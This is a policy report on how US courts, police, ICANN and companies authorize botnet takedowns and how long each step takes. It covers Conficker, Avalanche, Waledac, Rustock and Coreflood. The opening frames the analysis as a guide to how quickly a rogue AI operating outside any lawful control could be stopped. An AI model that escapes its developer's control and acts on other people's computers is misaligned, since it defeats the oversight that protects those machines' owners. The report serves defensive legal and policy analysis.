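# How Long It Takes to Authorize Botnet Takedowns and Network Disruption, and What That Predicts for a Rogue AI

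## How a takedown is authorized and how to measure the time it takes

A botnet is a network of infected computers or devices that one operator controls remotely. A botnet takedown cuts the operator off from those devices or removes the malicious software (malware) from them. Police forces, prosecutors, armed forces and companies have all carried out takedowns, and they usually need permission first, because the domain names, servers and infected machines belong to other people. How long that permission takes, and whether the delay comes from the court or from something else, also matters for the newer problem of a rogue AI, which is an AI system that acts on computers while neither its developer nor any lawful operator controls it. Anyone trying to stop such a system on other people's machines would have to start with much the same laws.

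### How a botnet works

The operator first gets malware onto machines without their owners' knowledge, for instance through a software flaw, a guessed password or a file that looks harmless. Each infected machine then contacts a command-and-control server for instructions, such as to send spam, record passwords or flood a website with traffic. The operator does not need to be an expert. *Civil Cyberconflict* (Hiller, 2015), a legal history of Microsoft's lawsuits against botnets, reports that in 2012 a customer could rent a botnet for $2 an hour or buy one for $700.

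A botnet's weak point is that each infected machine has to find its server. Malware often carries a domain name, which its holder can quickly point at a different computer anywhere in the world. An operator who loses a server can therefore rent another and redirect the name. Seizing the name may not be enough either, because some malware has more than one way to find a server. *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Seizure Warrant*, sworn by FBI agent Michael McKeown in May 2018, describes two methods in VPNFilter, a botnet of home routers and storage devices. The malware picked at random one of several accounts on Photobucket, an image-hosting website, and downloaded a picture whose hidden data encoded the numerical address of a server. If that failed, it turned to the domain toknowall.com. Other malware contains a domain generation algorithm, code that computes a changing list of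 names where it will look for instructions, so defenders must block many names while the operator needs to register only one.

Some botnets have no central server. Their infected machines pass commands to one another in a peer-to-peer network, so a defender who removes one machine does not disable the rest.

### Where defenders can interrupt it

A takedown can act on domain names, servers, network traffic or the victims' own machines, and different people must consent in each case.

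To take over a domain name, defenders usually need the cooperation of the registry, the company that runs a top-level domain such as .com, or of the registrar that sold the name. Either may act voluntarily under its contract terms, or a court may order it to. The registry can redirect the name to a sinkhole, a server that defenders control, so that infected devices report there instead. Blocking names that nobody has yet registered can also require a waiver from ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system. Seizing names works best when the malware has no alternative to them. On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced court-authorized seizures of domains behind QScan and QTRouter, two hacking platforms of a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Help Net Security's *FBI takes down China-linked hacking network behind attacks on NASA* (2026), the group had written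 those domains into the malware itself and used them for communication and authentication, so the seizures made both tools inoperable.

Servers belong to hosting companies, which can disconnect a customer on their own authority. In May 2026 Dutch police traced the 200 control servers of Asocks, a service that rented out access to hijacked household devices, to one provider in the Netherlands. Tech Times' *Botnet Takedown Dismantled 200 Servers* (2026) says the police seized all 200, but it quotes a statement from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre that the police seized several servers for the investigation and the provider took the botnet offline. The provider didn't need a court order to do so. The malware stayed on at least 17 million devices, and a new operator who could reach them could use it.

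Internet service providers can block traffic between their customers and a control server. Each provider decides for its own network, under its contracts and local law, so a block at one provider doesn't protect another provider's customers. Providers also know which subscriber is using an IP address, and defenders often want that information more than the block.

Action on the victims' machines is the most thorough and the most intrusive. Owners can consent, but a botnet may include hundreds of thousands of machines whose owners don't know they are infected. A judge's warrant then takes the place of their consent. In November 2026 US authorities used court authorization to remove Gootloader, malware that gave ransomware gangs a way in, from more than 100 servers, and they also seized domain names. RTTNews' *Gootloader Malware That Infected Over 25000 Systems Worldwide Dismantled* (2026)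 adds that the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organization, worked with internet providers to find infected systems and help notify their owners. A single operation may therefore need several permissions, and the slowest can determine when it happens.

### The civil instruments

A company that wants a court's help against a botnet has to sue. Its main tool is the ex parte temporary restraining order, a short-lived civil order that a court grants without notifying the other side. The operator isn't notified because a few days' warning could be enough time to move to new servers.

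Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, sets out when a court can issue a temporary restraining order without notice to the opponent. Specific facts in an affidavit or a sworn complaint must clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury will follow before the court can hear the opponent. The applicant's lawyer must also certify in writing any efforts to give notice and why the court should not require it. The order may last up to 14 days, and the court can extend it by up to another 14 days for good cause. Because the court can act before hearing the opponent, the rule provides for an early hearing on a longer-lasting preliminary injunction and lets the opponent ask the court to dissolve the order on two days' notice. A private plaintiff must also post security against the costs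 of a wrongful order, but the United States does not have to.

Under Rule 65, the court may forbid or require any acts that its order describes in reasonable detail, which in a botnet case can include redirecting domain names and disconnecting servers. But the order binds only the parties, their agents and those in active concert with them, and only once they have actual notice of it.

The Attorney General can also bring a civil action to enjoin fraud under 18 U.S.C. § 1345. Congress created this action in 1984 because criminal cases are slow. According to the legislative history quoted by Raspanti and Abay (2024), months or years often pass before a case is ready for prosecution. Under § 1345, the court must proceed "as soon as practicable" and may issue a restraining order at any time before the final decision if one is warranted to prevent "a continuing and substantial injury". The statute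 requires no bond. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern the case, so an order without notice must still satisfy Rule 65(b).

Prosecutors used this power against Coreflood, a botnet of hundreds of thousands of computers that stole banking credentials. According to the Justice Department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size*, a federal court in Connecticut granted a temporary restraining order on 12 April 2011 and later continued it as a preliminary injunction. Prosecutors used the same power in 2014 against Gameover Zeus, which had cost American victims an estimated $100 million or more.

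Both botnets robbed bank customers, which mattered because Section 1345 covers only mail, wire and bank fraud, false claims and statements to the government, and banking and health care offences. Leslie Caldwell, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, explained in *Assuring Authority for Courts to Shut Down Botnets* that federal courts could enjoin certain frauds and illegal wiretapping, but that a botnet that floods websites with traffic, harvests email addresses or breaks into other computers may commit neither. She proposed adding hacking that affects 100 or more computers, and argued that the government would still have to show, as it does now, that it is likely to win and that the public interest favours an injunction. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Recommendation 4.5.3* (2022) contained draft wording with the same threshold. Congress appears not to have adopted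 it, judging by the copy of the statute in PolicyRisk's *§1345 Injunctions against fraud*, updated in April 2026. Whether the government can use its fastest lawsuit therefore depends on what the botnet does, regardless of how many machines it holds.

### The warrants

Criminal investigators have two other tools. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1030(i), a person convicted of computer crime forfeits personal property used to commit it, and the government treats a domain name as such property. Under 21 U.S.C. § 853(f), the government can seize the property before a conviction by applying for a warrant the same way it would for a search warrant. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the property would be subject to forfeiture upon conviction and that a restraining order might not keep it available. Probable cause is a lower standard than the "clearly show" of Rule 65(b), and the government does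 not need to have a defendant in custody or even know the defendant's name. McKeown's affidavit, for example, attributed VPNFilter to a hacking group without identifying any of its members.

Restraining orders and seizure warrants also have different time limits. A restraining order issued under § 853(e) before any indictment lasts at most 14 days if the court grants it without notice, or 90 days if the court first gives notice and holds a hearing, unless it is extended. Section 853(f) sets no comparable expiry for a seizure. In the VPNFilter case, the warrant directed the registry to lock the domain until forfeiture proceedings ended and to point it at name servers chosen by the FBI. A seizure warrant only lets the government take control of the domain, so the routers remain infected.

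The FBI needs a remote-access warrant under Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure to reach the devices themselves. According to Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure*, the investigation must concern damage to computers under 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5), and the damaged machines must be in five or more federal judicial districts. A magistrate judge in any district where activities related to the crime may have occurred can then issue one warrant for all the machines, on probable cause. Officers must execute it within 14 days, and in the daytime unless the judge finds good cause for another time. The judge can take the application by telephone or other reliable electronic means.

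The rule permits officers to search media and to seize or copy information, but it does not mention deletion. In April 2021, the FBI applied to remove web shells (small programs that give an intruder remote control) from Microsoft Exchange email servers. It asked to copy each web shell as evidence and then send a command to delete it. According to the papers attached to *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (Lowery and McIntyre, 2021), the request covered only listed web shells on servers in the United States, for 14 days, and excluded any other content on those machines.

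### The 2016 amendment to Rule 41

Before 1 December 2016, such a warrant did not exist. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposed Changes to Rule 41* (2016) explains that a magistrate judge could authorize searches only of property within her own district, with limited exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* distinguishes two problems this caused. If a suspect hid a computer's location, investigators could not tell which court to ask. A Texas magistrate judge, Stephen Smith, refused a warrant in 2013 partly on this ground. With a botnet, investigators might know where the computers were, but the computers could be in many districts. The Justice Department said it would have to apply in all 94 districts, which it called "impossible as a practical matter". The amendment addressed both problems by letting one judge authorize remote searches outside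 her district.

The American Civil Liberties Union opposed the change because the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe particularly the place officers will search. It argued that one warrant for many computers would often neither describe them that way nor show probable cause as to their owners. Other opponents pointed out that government malware can destroy data or spread to bystanders, that prosecutors could seek out a sympathetic judge, and that only the government's lawyer is present to explain the technology. The new notice clause required "reasonable efforts" to reach the owner, which critics thought too weak. Many also believed that Congress, not a committee of judges, should decide whether to grant a power to hack. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Ted Poe introduced bills to block the change, but they did not pass.

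The rules committee replied that it was changing only venue (which court may hear the application) and that courts would settle the constitutional questions case by case. Its answer on notice was fair, since officers who search a house do not always find the owner either. It mostly postponed the argument about particularity. Techdirt's *FBI Flexes Rule 41 Powers, Uses Remote Access Technique* returned to that argument over the Exchange operation, noting that nobody suspected the server owners of a crime and that the FBI could only presume the servers were in the United States. The limits on that operation came from the wording of the FBI's own application, and a later application could be broader.

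The amendment saved time by allowing one application to replace up to 94. But the Justice Department had sent its proposal in September 2013, so it took more than three years to get the general authority. Where no suitable legal instrument exists, the relevant delay is the time it takes to create one.

### Servers abroad

Section 853(l) gives US courts jurisdiction to enter forfeiture orders regardless of where the property is. But it does not oblige a hosting company in another country to obey those orders, and American agents who entered the company's premises to take a server would ordinarily be breaking local law.

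The formal way around this is mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to gather evidence or seize property for it. Prosecutors write a request that sets out the facts, the offence and the measures they want. Their central authority, usually in the justice ministry, sends it to its counterpart abroad. Officials there check it against the treaty and their own law, and often ask whether the conduct would be a crime in their country too. If the request passes, a local prosecutor seeks whatever order local law requires, and local police carry it out. A foreign server therefore adds a second authorization, with its own paperwork, legal test and queue, and servers in several countries can require a separate authorization in each.

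Investigators can sometimes avoid the request. The sellers of toknowall.com were in the Bahamas, but the FBI addressed its warrant to VeriSign, the registry for .com, which is in Virginia. Foreign police may also open their own case. Asocks had infected devices in 163 countries, but Dutch authorities could act under Dutch law because every control server was in the Netherlands. The number of authorizations depends on the places where defenders have to intervene, and these can be far fewer than the places where the victims live.

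### Four intervals

Cases are easier to compare when each is divided into four intervals. Preparation time runs from the first documented awareness of the threat to the application for permission. Decision time runs from the application to the signed order or approval, and execution time runs from that order or approval to the completed action. Length of effect runs from the action to the botnet's documented return. In the following invented timeline, the FBI obtains a remote-access warrant and removes malware from machines in the United States.

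| Date (invented) | Event | Interval that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | A security company reports the botnet to the FBI | |
| 14 May | An agent begins to draft the affidavit | |
| 9 June | Prosecutors file the application | Preparation time: 98 days |
| 10 June | The magistrate judge signs the warrant | Decision time: 1 day |
| 13 June | The FBI finishes removing the malware | Execution time: 3 days |
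| 1 September | Researchers find the botnet active again | Length of effect: 80 days |

The FBI acts 102 days after the first report, and the court accounts for one of them. Legal requirements also took up some of the 98 days, because meeting the legal test meant identifying machines, establishing which districts they were in, drafting the application, and getting approval inside the Justice Department. A faster judge would therefore save at most a day, while a lower burden of proof might save weeks.

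Now suppose that the botnet also has a control server abroad, that the request for assistance goes out on 20 May, and that the foreign judge signs on 24 June. If the agencies want to act everywhere at once, the American warrant, signed on 10 June, has to wait two weeks, until the last day it is valid. Sensible prosecutors would therefore wait to apply until the foreign partners were nearly ready. The wait for the foreign court would then appear in the American record as preparation time, and the American decision would look quick partly because of when the prosecutors chose to apply.

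The evidence for real cases is less detailed than the table. Investigators usually ask the court to seal their filings to avoid warning the operator. McKeown requested sealing and a 30-day delay of notice. The Exchange papers became public, with passages redacted, on 13 April 2021, after the operation had ended. Unsuccessful applications may never become public, so the known cases lean towards those that went well.

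Filings also tend to give the date but not the hour. McKeown swore his affidavit on "this 22nd day of May, 2018", with no time of day. If an application is dated Tuesday and the order Wednesday, the judge may have taken anywhere from a few minutes to nearly two days. The rules do require the time on some documents. A restraining order issued without notice must state the hour the court issued it, and an officer must write the exact time of execution on a warrant. But that copy of the warrant goes back to the court, and the public often sees only the affidavit and a press release.

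The date drafting began is even harder to find, because no rule requires anyone to record it. The first documented awareness is also only an approximation, because an agency may have been watching a botnet long before the earliest date it discloses. The VPNFilter and Exchange affidavits both include a standard warning that they do not contain everything the agent knows. Preparation times calculated from such documents are therefore minimums. The length of a takedown's effect, by contrast, tends to be overestimated, because a botnet can be back for some time before a researcher notices and publishes.

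## Conficker and Avalanche: blocking domain names before they are registered

The orders and warrants described so far mostly apply to a domain name, server or device that already exists. When a botnet uses a domain generation algorithm, defenders must act on names nobody has registered yet, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them at dozens of registries. Conficker and Avalanche shaped the procedures registries now use for such names.

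### How a domain generation algorithm works

The malware and its operator run the same calculation, usually starting from the date, so both get the same domain names without communicating. For example, an invented algorithm could produce three four-letter names a day, with the letters numbered from a = 0 to z = 25. For the first letter of the day's nth name, it adds the day, the month and 7n. For each later letter, it multiplies the previous letter's number by 5 and adds 1. If a result is above 25, it divides the result by 26 and keeps the remainder. On 14 March, the first name starts with 14 + 3 + 7 = 24, which is y. The next letter is 5 × 24 + 1 = 121, which leaves a remainder of 17, or r.

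| Date | First name | Second name | Third name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | yrip.example | fabg.example | mjux.example |
| 15 March | zwhk.example | gfab.example | nots.example |

Each infected device tries the day's three names. Usually none of them exists, and the device tries the next day's names. When the operator wants to send instructions, he registers one of that day's names and points it at his server.

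A researcher who extracts the formula from a copy of the malware can compute the same list for any future date. But if defenders block five of the six names above and miss nots.example, the operator can register it for 15 March and reach every device that checks in that day. He can then send those devices a new version of the malware with a different formula, which makes the defenders' list useless. In ICANN's *CPH DNS Abuse Comm Update* (2026), the transcript of an 11 March session in Mumbai, Gabriel Andrews said that one failure is enough for the operator of a real botnet to regain control. Andrews co-chairs the Public Safety Working Group, which represents law enforcement within ICANN.

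### Conficker

Researchers discovered Conficker, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), in late 2008. According to figures that Dennis Tan of the registries' group gave at the Mumbai session, its first version generated 250 names a day across five top-level domains. After defenders detected it, a second version appeared that generated about as many names across eight top-level domains. The third generated 50,000 a day across more than 100. At that rate, defenders had to deal with about 18 million names a year, up from about 91,000 with the first version.

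The number of top-level domains mattered as much as the number of names, because defenders needed the help of every registry involved. Some of those registries ran country domains such as .ie, which ICANN's contracts don't cover.

Volunteers in the Conficker Working Group organized the response. ICANN helped to connect security researchers and police with the registries, which blocked the names or registered them in advance. ICANN's *Expedited Registry Security Request Process Posted* (2009) explains that, under its contract, a registry for a generic domain such as .com could register names to itself only through an accredited registrar and would ordinarily have owed ICANN fees for them. ICANN gave the registries verbal approval and waived the fees. The announcement does not date that approval, so it doesn't show how long the decision took, but there was no form or set procedure. John Crain,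 an ICANN official who took part, recalled in Mumbai that "we were kind of making it up as we went along".

Tan concluded that block lists at registries do not scale. They also leave the worm on victims' machines. Crain said the domain industry had thought mainly about cutting off communication, while police and security specialists cared more about finding and helping victims.

### The waiver that followed

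By early October 2009, less than a year after the worm was discovered, ICANN had turned its verbal approval into a written procedure, the Expedited Registry Security Request (ERSR). Under it, a registry describes a present or imminent security incident and asks ICANN to exempt it from a specific provision of its contract for as long as the response requires. The request can also cover action the registry has already taken.

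Registrars could not apply at first. At another Mumbai session, Mukesh Chulani of ICANN explained that courts had begun to name registrars in orders too, but registrars still had to pay ICANN's fees on the names (ICANN, *Progressing the DNS Abuse Mitigation Agenda*, 2026). In July 2021 the chair of ICANN's board told the registries that registrars would soon be able to apply (Botterman, *DNS Abuse Update*, 2021). ICANN made the change in August and renamed the procedure the Security Response Waiver (SRW).

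ICANN's *Security Response Waiver (SRW) Requests for Registrars* lists three situations in which a registrar may apply:

- malicious activity is severe enough to threaten a generic top-level domain or the domain name system;
- an event threatens the registration of names at that registrar;
- a court order requires the registrar to act against a specific security threat.

The registrar states which provisions it wants ICANN to waive, such as the fee on each transaction, and whether it needs an answer before it acts. ICANN may then ask the police or a security researcher to confirm the incident.

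In June 2021 the registries' group and the Public Safety Working Group announced a voluntary framework on domain generation algorithms, which distinguishes between reserving a name and creating it. A registry can reserve a name at once, without a waiver or other permission from ICANN, by putting it on a list of names that nobody may register. Infected devices that look for the name then find nothing, so defenders do not learn where those devices are. A registry that creates a name registers it itself and can point it at a sinkhole, which records the addresses of infected devices so that internet providers can warn the owners. Creating names requires ICANN's permission and normally a fee, so the framework includes a template for the waiver request.

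ICANN promises registrars a written answer within 15 calendar days of receiving all the information it needs. For urgent matters it promises a faster answer but sets no deadline. It has answered registries sooner than 15 days. *Expedited Registry Security Request Process* (ICANN) reports that ICANN took an average of 2 business days to issue a waiver in 2019 and about 4 in 2020. Registries made four requests each year, covering roughly 5,600 names in 2019 and 1,600 in 2020. *Registrars to get more domain takedown powers* (Murphy, 2021) reports that ICANN granted all four requests in 2020 but on average missed its target of three business days.

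These averages are based on eight requests and exclude the time before ICANN had a complete questionnaire. The count of names also leaves out continuing operations by police and registries, which presumably explains why it is so small. It is unclear whether ICANN has become faster or slower since. ICANN's *Security Response Waiver Request Metrics* lists five yearly measures, including the number of requests and their outcomes, but not response time.

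The wait for a waiver need not delay a takedown, because the registry can act first and apply afterwards. Neylon (2021), who runs an Irish registrar, found the arrangement odd in *ICANN Expands Contractual Waiver for Security Issues to Registrars*, both because registries can apply afterwards and because a court order would override an ICANN contract. Neylon expected that ICANN would often grant waivers after the fact. Yet in 2019 and 2020, registries made seven of the eight requests before they acted. They seem to have preferred certainty about the fees and the contract to saving a few days. A registry in a hurry could also reserve most of the names immediately and wait for permission only for those it wanted to sinkhole.

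### Avalanche

Avalanche operated from about 2009 until police in several countries acted against it in 2016. Its victims suffered ransomware attacks and bank fraud, and the operators used infected machines to send phishing messages. Andrews, who had just spoken to the FBI agent on the case, said the FBI did not open the investigation and that he thought it had begun in Germany.

Avalanche's operators registered names with several registrars while testing whether others would notice and block its distinctive names, according to ICANN's *Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025). If a registrar failed to suspend a name, the operators used it again in later attacks.

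More than 40 generic and country domain registries around the world took part in the Avalanche operation. From 2016 to 2019, they and the police seized, blocked or sinkholed about 800,000 domain names a year. That averages about 2,200 a day, far fewer than Conficker's last version generated but too many to handle one by one.

Some registries wanted a court order before they would act, so the American authorities obtained seizure orders and passed them to the registries. Each order covered the hundreds of thousands of names that the algorithm would produce over the following year, and a year later the authorities had to go back to court with a new list. Andrews objected that this could go on forever for one botnet in one country, and that more botnets like it would overload the courts.

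Registries outside the United States added further steps. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network's *Improving the Workflow of Fighting Botnets* (2022) describes the general problem. A registry in another country may insist on an order from its own courts, which can require a request for mutual legal assistance, or on a foreign order that a local court has recognized. Each generic registry must also file its own waiver request, which describes an operation that is still secret. If the plan leaks, the botnet's operator can change the algorithm before the takedown. Police therefore want to tell as few people as possible, but registries all over the world must have the list on the same day for the takedown to work.

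Avalanche's seven years of activity should not be counted as time spent preparing the takedown. Neither Andrews nor the ICANN report says when police first knew of the botnet or when anyone applied for the first order, so the case cannot show how much of the delay came from courts. It does show that one authorization may not be enough. Preparation, decision and execution had to be repeated every year, and a renewal one day late would have left that day's domain names open to the operators.

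### Proposals to save time

Reserving names is the simplest way to avoid the courts. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network notes that a registry can do it without a court order or a waiver if its own terms of service allow it. But investigators learn nothing about the botnet or its operator from names that lead nowhere, so the Policy Network suggests that registries disable most of the names and sinkhole a few. Registries may still demand an order for the sinkholed names, since handing control of a domain to the police closely resembles a seizure.

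Another proposal is "evergreen" wording, which lets a registry keep acting against the same botnet as new lists of names arrive. In a court order, this wording would have made it unnecessary to return to court every year for Avalanche. But the judge who signs such an order examines only the first list, so any mistakes in later lists would reach the registries without judicial review. Some companies already obtain court orders with evergreen terms in civil suits against botnets.

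A waiver can be evergreen in two ways. ICANN can let a registry act against every later version of the same botnet without filing again, or it can agree in advance that the registry may act against any botnet and notify ICANN afterwards. Crain's experience supports the second, more permissive version. On 10 March 2026 he told an ICANN session in Mumbai that he did not think ICANN had ever refused a request, and he repeated the point the next day. This is one official's recollection, though it agrees with Murphy's report for 2020. If ICANN approves every request, reviewing them in advance delays registries by days and blocks no requests. The review may still help if registries submit only well-founded requests because they expect questions.

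Tan proposed a single mechanism that would issue waivers to all affected registries at once. The NetBeacon Institute, a non-profit that works against domain abuse, proposed a more detailed version, which ICANN's issue report summarizes. Police or another trusted party would send their evidence to ICANN, which would check it, issue waivers or notices to every affected registry, and coordinate a simultaneous response. Registries that relied on ICANN in good faith would not have to fear a breach of contract.

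A single waiver would probably save more paperwork than time. Forty registries can file their requests in parallel, so if ICANN can process them together, all forty answers would still take about four days. The greater benefit would be giving every registry the same checked list on the same day, because the block is complete only when the slowest registry has acted. Country registries would remain outside ICANN's authority, but Crain said that most of those he had worked with took part voluntarily. The Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network suggests reaching country registries through national computer emergency response teams, which often already work closely with them and could vouch for the threat.

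### Wrongly blocked names and weak evidence

All these proposals assume that the list is correct, but criminals try to make it unsafe to use. Crain said that they include live domain names and the names of critical services on it, and that some algorithms produce names that look entirely legitimate. In the invented example above, nots.example could easily belong to someone.

According to the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, less than 1% of Avalanche's 800,000 domain names were already registered, though that could still mean several thousand. For each one, investigators had to find out whether the botnet's operators had registered it in advance or it belonged to an innocent person. A court order to seize every name on such a list could take innocent people's domains.

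Andrews wanted police to treat registered and unregistered names differently. A registry that blocks an unregistered name loses at most a sale, but blocking a registered one can shut down a business's website and email. He therefore recommended extra checks for registered names, especially as a name is usually dangerous only while the malware is using it, typically for a day to a week. In theory a registry could block a name for 48 hours and then release it, but Crain said that during Conficker and Avalanche most registries had no system for doing so. They entered the names by hand and left them blocked. Some now have block lists of hundreds of thousands of names, many of which arguably no longer need blocking.

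Registries also have no agreed standard for the evidence that should accompany a list. Crain asked how a registry can know that the sender has done the necessary checks. The sender must also trust the registry, because anyone who obtains a list of future names can register one and take control of the botnet.

Michele Neylon, the registrar who found the waiver odd, said in Mumbai that after ICANN tightened its contracts on abuse in 2024, some registries took down domains because of a single anonymous report on social media. His side then needed two or three days, about as long as ICANN took to grant a waiver, to find the right person at the registry and get the domain back. Everything connected to the domain was offline during that time. He also warned that businesses could file false reports against competitors. These were ordinary abuse complaints, but the owner of a name on a faulty list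 would face the same problem.

As a compromise, defenders could block unregistered names quickly and check registered ones carefully. The quick blocking would cover more than 99% of a list like Avalanche's with little risk to anyone. But an operator needs only one name, and he can register it months ahead and put a plausible website on it so that defenders have to check it. The total time then depends on how long they take to check the registered names.

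### ICANN's policy work since December 2025

In the issue report of December 2025, ICANN staff advised the council that makes policy for generic domains. They identified a lack of coordination against domain generation algorithms as one of three priorities. Police have to contact each registry separately, which causes delays and inconsistent responses. Staff thought all three priorities were suitable for binding policy but recommended it for only two: checks on an abusive customer's other domains and safeguards on automated bulk registration by new customers. They preferred non-binding best practices for the algorithms, which they expected to be quicker. In its summary of the public comments, ICANN (2025) reports that most commenters supported further work on the algorithms but disagreed about whether the result should be binding.

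The council followed the staff's advice. On 11 December 2025 it approved two policy processes, neither on domain generation algorithms, according to CADE's *GNSO Council advances DNS abuse policy work and reviews data disclosure mechanisms*. The first, on a customer's other domains, began work in Mumbai in March 2026. Tan told the session there that this process would not help with the algorithms, because it deals with registered names and the algorithms mostly produce unregistered ones.

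At the same meeting, Naoum Mengoudis of the Greek police argued for starting with best practices and possibly adding binding policy later so that every registry would comply. By June, when ICANN met in Seville, webhosting.today's *ICANN Meets June 8* (2026) reported that the work on algorithms was on a faster, parallel track and that participants were still exploring whether they could keep it outside the full policy process. *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing for that meeting by ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, listed a centralized mechanism against these botnets as a topic for further work. Protection for the owners of wrongly blocked names is also unfinished. According to Payne (2026), the free-expression organization Article 19 spoke about the risks of blocking domains, and participants postponed discussion of remedies for domain owners because they exceeded the scope of the first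 policy process.

That process gives an idea of how long the binding route takes. The council asked for the issue report in August 2025, and the final report is due to reach the council by June 2027, according to slides from ICANN's non-commercial group, the NCSG (2026). That is 22 months before the council can vote on the result, for a topic that commenters broadly supported. A central system for sharing lists could take longer. Crain said it would probably be a multi-year project and that ICANN had neither planned nor budgeted for it. ICANN's staff had recommended something similar in 2010, after Conficker, but the idea, in his words, "died on the vine".

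## Civil restraining orders: Microsoft's cases from Waledac to Lumma Stealer

ICANN's waiver lets registries block a botnet's domain names but doesn't require them to, and hosting companies can also ignore requests to disconnect servers. When researchers at the security firm LastLine asked hosts to disconnect the Pushdo botnet, some hosts did nothing, and only about 20 of the 30 servers went offline. Spam fell but soon began to rise again (Prince, 2010, *Microsoft Scores Court Victory Against Waledac Botnet*). Since 2010 Microsoft has dealt with this problem by suing botnet operators in US federal courts and asking judges to order registries and hosts to act.

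### What the company asks for

A private company has to show that the botnet injured it. This was fairly easy for Microsoft in its first botnet suit, over the spam botnet Waledac. Waledac's malware altered Windows and installed fake security software, and thousands of customers complained to Microsoft because they thought its products were at fault.

Hiller lists the legal claims Microsoft based on these facts. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, lets a victim sue if, for example, an intrusion causes losses of at least $5,000. The CAN-SPAM Act lets an email provider sue over deceptive messages, and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act covers the interception of private messages. Microsoft also claimed misuse of its trademarks and trespass to chattels, a common-law claim for interfering with someone's movable property, in this case computers. Microsoft can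 therefore sue over break-ins or spam, which the Justice Department's civil power may not cover.

Microsoft usually doesn't know who the operators are, so it sues "John Does", unnamed defendants it hopes to identify later. It files the papers under seal and asks for a temporary restraining order without notice to the defendants. Before the Waledac case, it considered using ICANN's procedure for domain disputes, but concluded that this would give the operators time to register new domains and update their code.

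The order formally restrains the operators, who will probably ignore it, so its instructions to other companies matter more. In the Waledac case, the court told VeriSign, the .com registry, to lock the domains, remove them from the file that makes .com names work, and preserve evidence. Microsoft then had to try to notify the defendants by email, fax, post, treaty channels and a public website. If the defendants don't respond, the court can issue a preliminary injunction and later a default judgment for the plaintiff.

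### Waledac, 2010

Microsoft filed the Waledac suit in Virginia on 22 February 2010. According to ABA Journal's *Wielding Sealed TRO, Microsoft Shuts Down 270+ Web Addresses*, Judge Leonie Brinkema held a private hearing and issued the order the same day. It covered 277 domains, and their owners had until 8 March to contest it. The domains were offline within 48 hours.

Preparation had taken much longer. Prince (2010), in *Microsoft Wins Botnet Battle in Court*, reports months of investigation with the security company Symantec, the Shadowserver Foundation, the University of Washington and others. Microsoft's lawyers studied how the Virginia court had ruled on earlier requests for unusual orders and wrote their request to answer the judges' known concerns. They also planned how to notify defendants with Chinese addresses, and notified them within 24 hours of the domains going offline.

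The order couldn't stop infected machines from passing commands to one another, so Microsoft and its partners disrupted that traffic by technical means. The order also didn't clean the machines. John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, compared the takedown to pulling dandelions, which grow right back. But six months later, Microsoft reported that the botnet's communications were still down and that it had seen no new infections, although about 58,000 infected addresses remained.

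A magistrate judge recommended a default judgment on 3 September 2010 and gave the defendants 14 days to object. The final judgment, which transferred the domains to Microsoft, probably dates from October. Hiller's notes date the proposed findings to 27 October, but they give the same date for the February complaint and restraining order, so it may be the date of the last entry in the file. The wait did little harm because the operators had already lost the domains in February. The operators did know about the case, and Microsoft told the court that they had tried to flood its law firm's website with traffic and had threatened a researcher.

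### Rustock and the companies that are not being sued

The next case, over the Rustock botnet, took longer to decide. Rustock had infected more than a million computers and at one point may have been the world's largest source of spam. Its malware took instructions from servers at fixed IP addresses, so Microsoft needed the servers themselves as well as the domain names. It had found 96 of these servers in the United States.

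According to Hiller, Microsoft filed its complaint on 9 February 2011, and the court in Washington State issued the restraining and seizure order 28 days later, on 9 March. The court had first asked what authority it had to give orders to companies that were not parties to the case. An ordinary restraining order would not bind a hosting company that unknowingly rented a server to a criminal. Microsoft replied on 1 March by citing the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". Courts had already used the Act to make telephone companies help with wiretaps.

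The court could order the servers seized under trademark law, which allows the seizure of counterfeit goods and the records connected with them. The judge added a handwritten note requiring strict compliance with that statute. US marshals then took the machines, accompanied by Microsoft's lawyers and experts. Microsoft announced the takedown on 17 March, according to the links in its *Digital Crimes Unit rescues 100s of millions of devices* (2019), so carrying out the order took at most eight days. One monitoring organization saw Rustock's spam fall from 1,000–2,000 emails a second to one or two a second.

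Much of the 28 days seems to have been spent on a question that later plaintiffs could answer by citing Rustock. When Microsoft sued over the Zeus botnets in March 2012, it could tell the court that orders without notice were "not uncommon when disabling dangerous botnets".

### Coreflood: the government uses the civil route

A month after the Rustock order, the Justice Department brought its own civil case over Coreflood, a botnet that had infected an estimated two million computers and had been active for at least ten years. Prosecutors filed a complaint against 13 John Does on 11 April 2011, and the court granted the restraining order the next day. The department also obtained criminal warrants to search servers across the country and seize 29 domain names.

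The restraining order went further than Microsoft's. It let the FBI replace the control servers with its own, wait for infected computers to request instructions, and answer with a command that temporarily stopped the malware. The FBI could send the command only to computers it reasonably believed were in the United States. It could record each computer's address, network port and time of contact, but none of the computer's contents. The court relied partly on "special needs" beyond ordinary law enforcement, namely protecting the public.

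Coreflood stayed on infected computers after it was stopped. The FBI sent internet providers the addresses of infected customers and contacted victims it could identify, including about 20 hospitals and health care companies and about 30 colleges or universities. It deleted the malware only from computers whose owners agreed in writing. Overall, the operation removed Coreflood from about 90% of infected computers in the United States.

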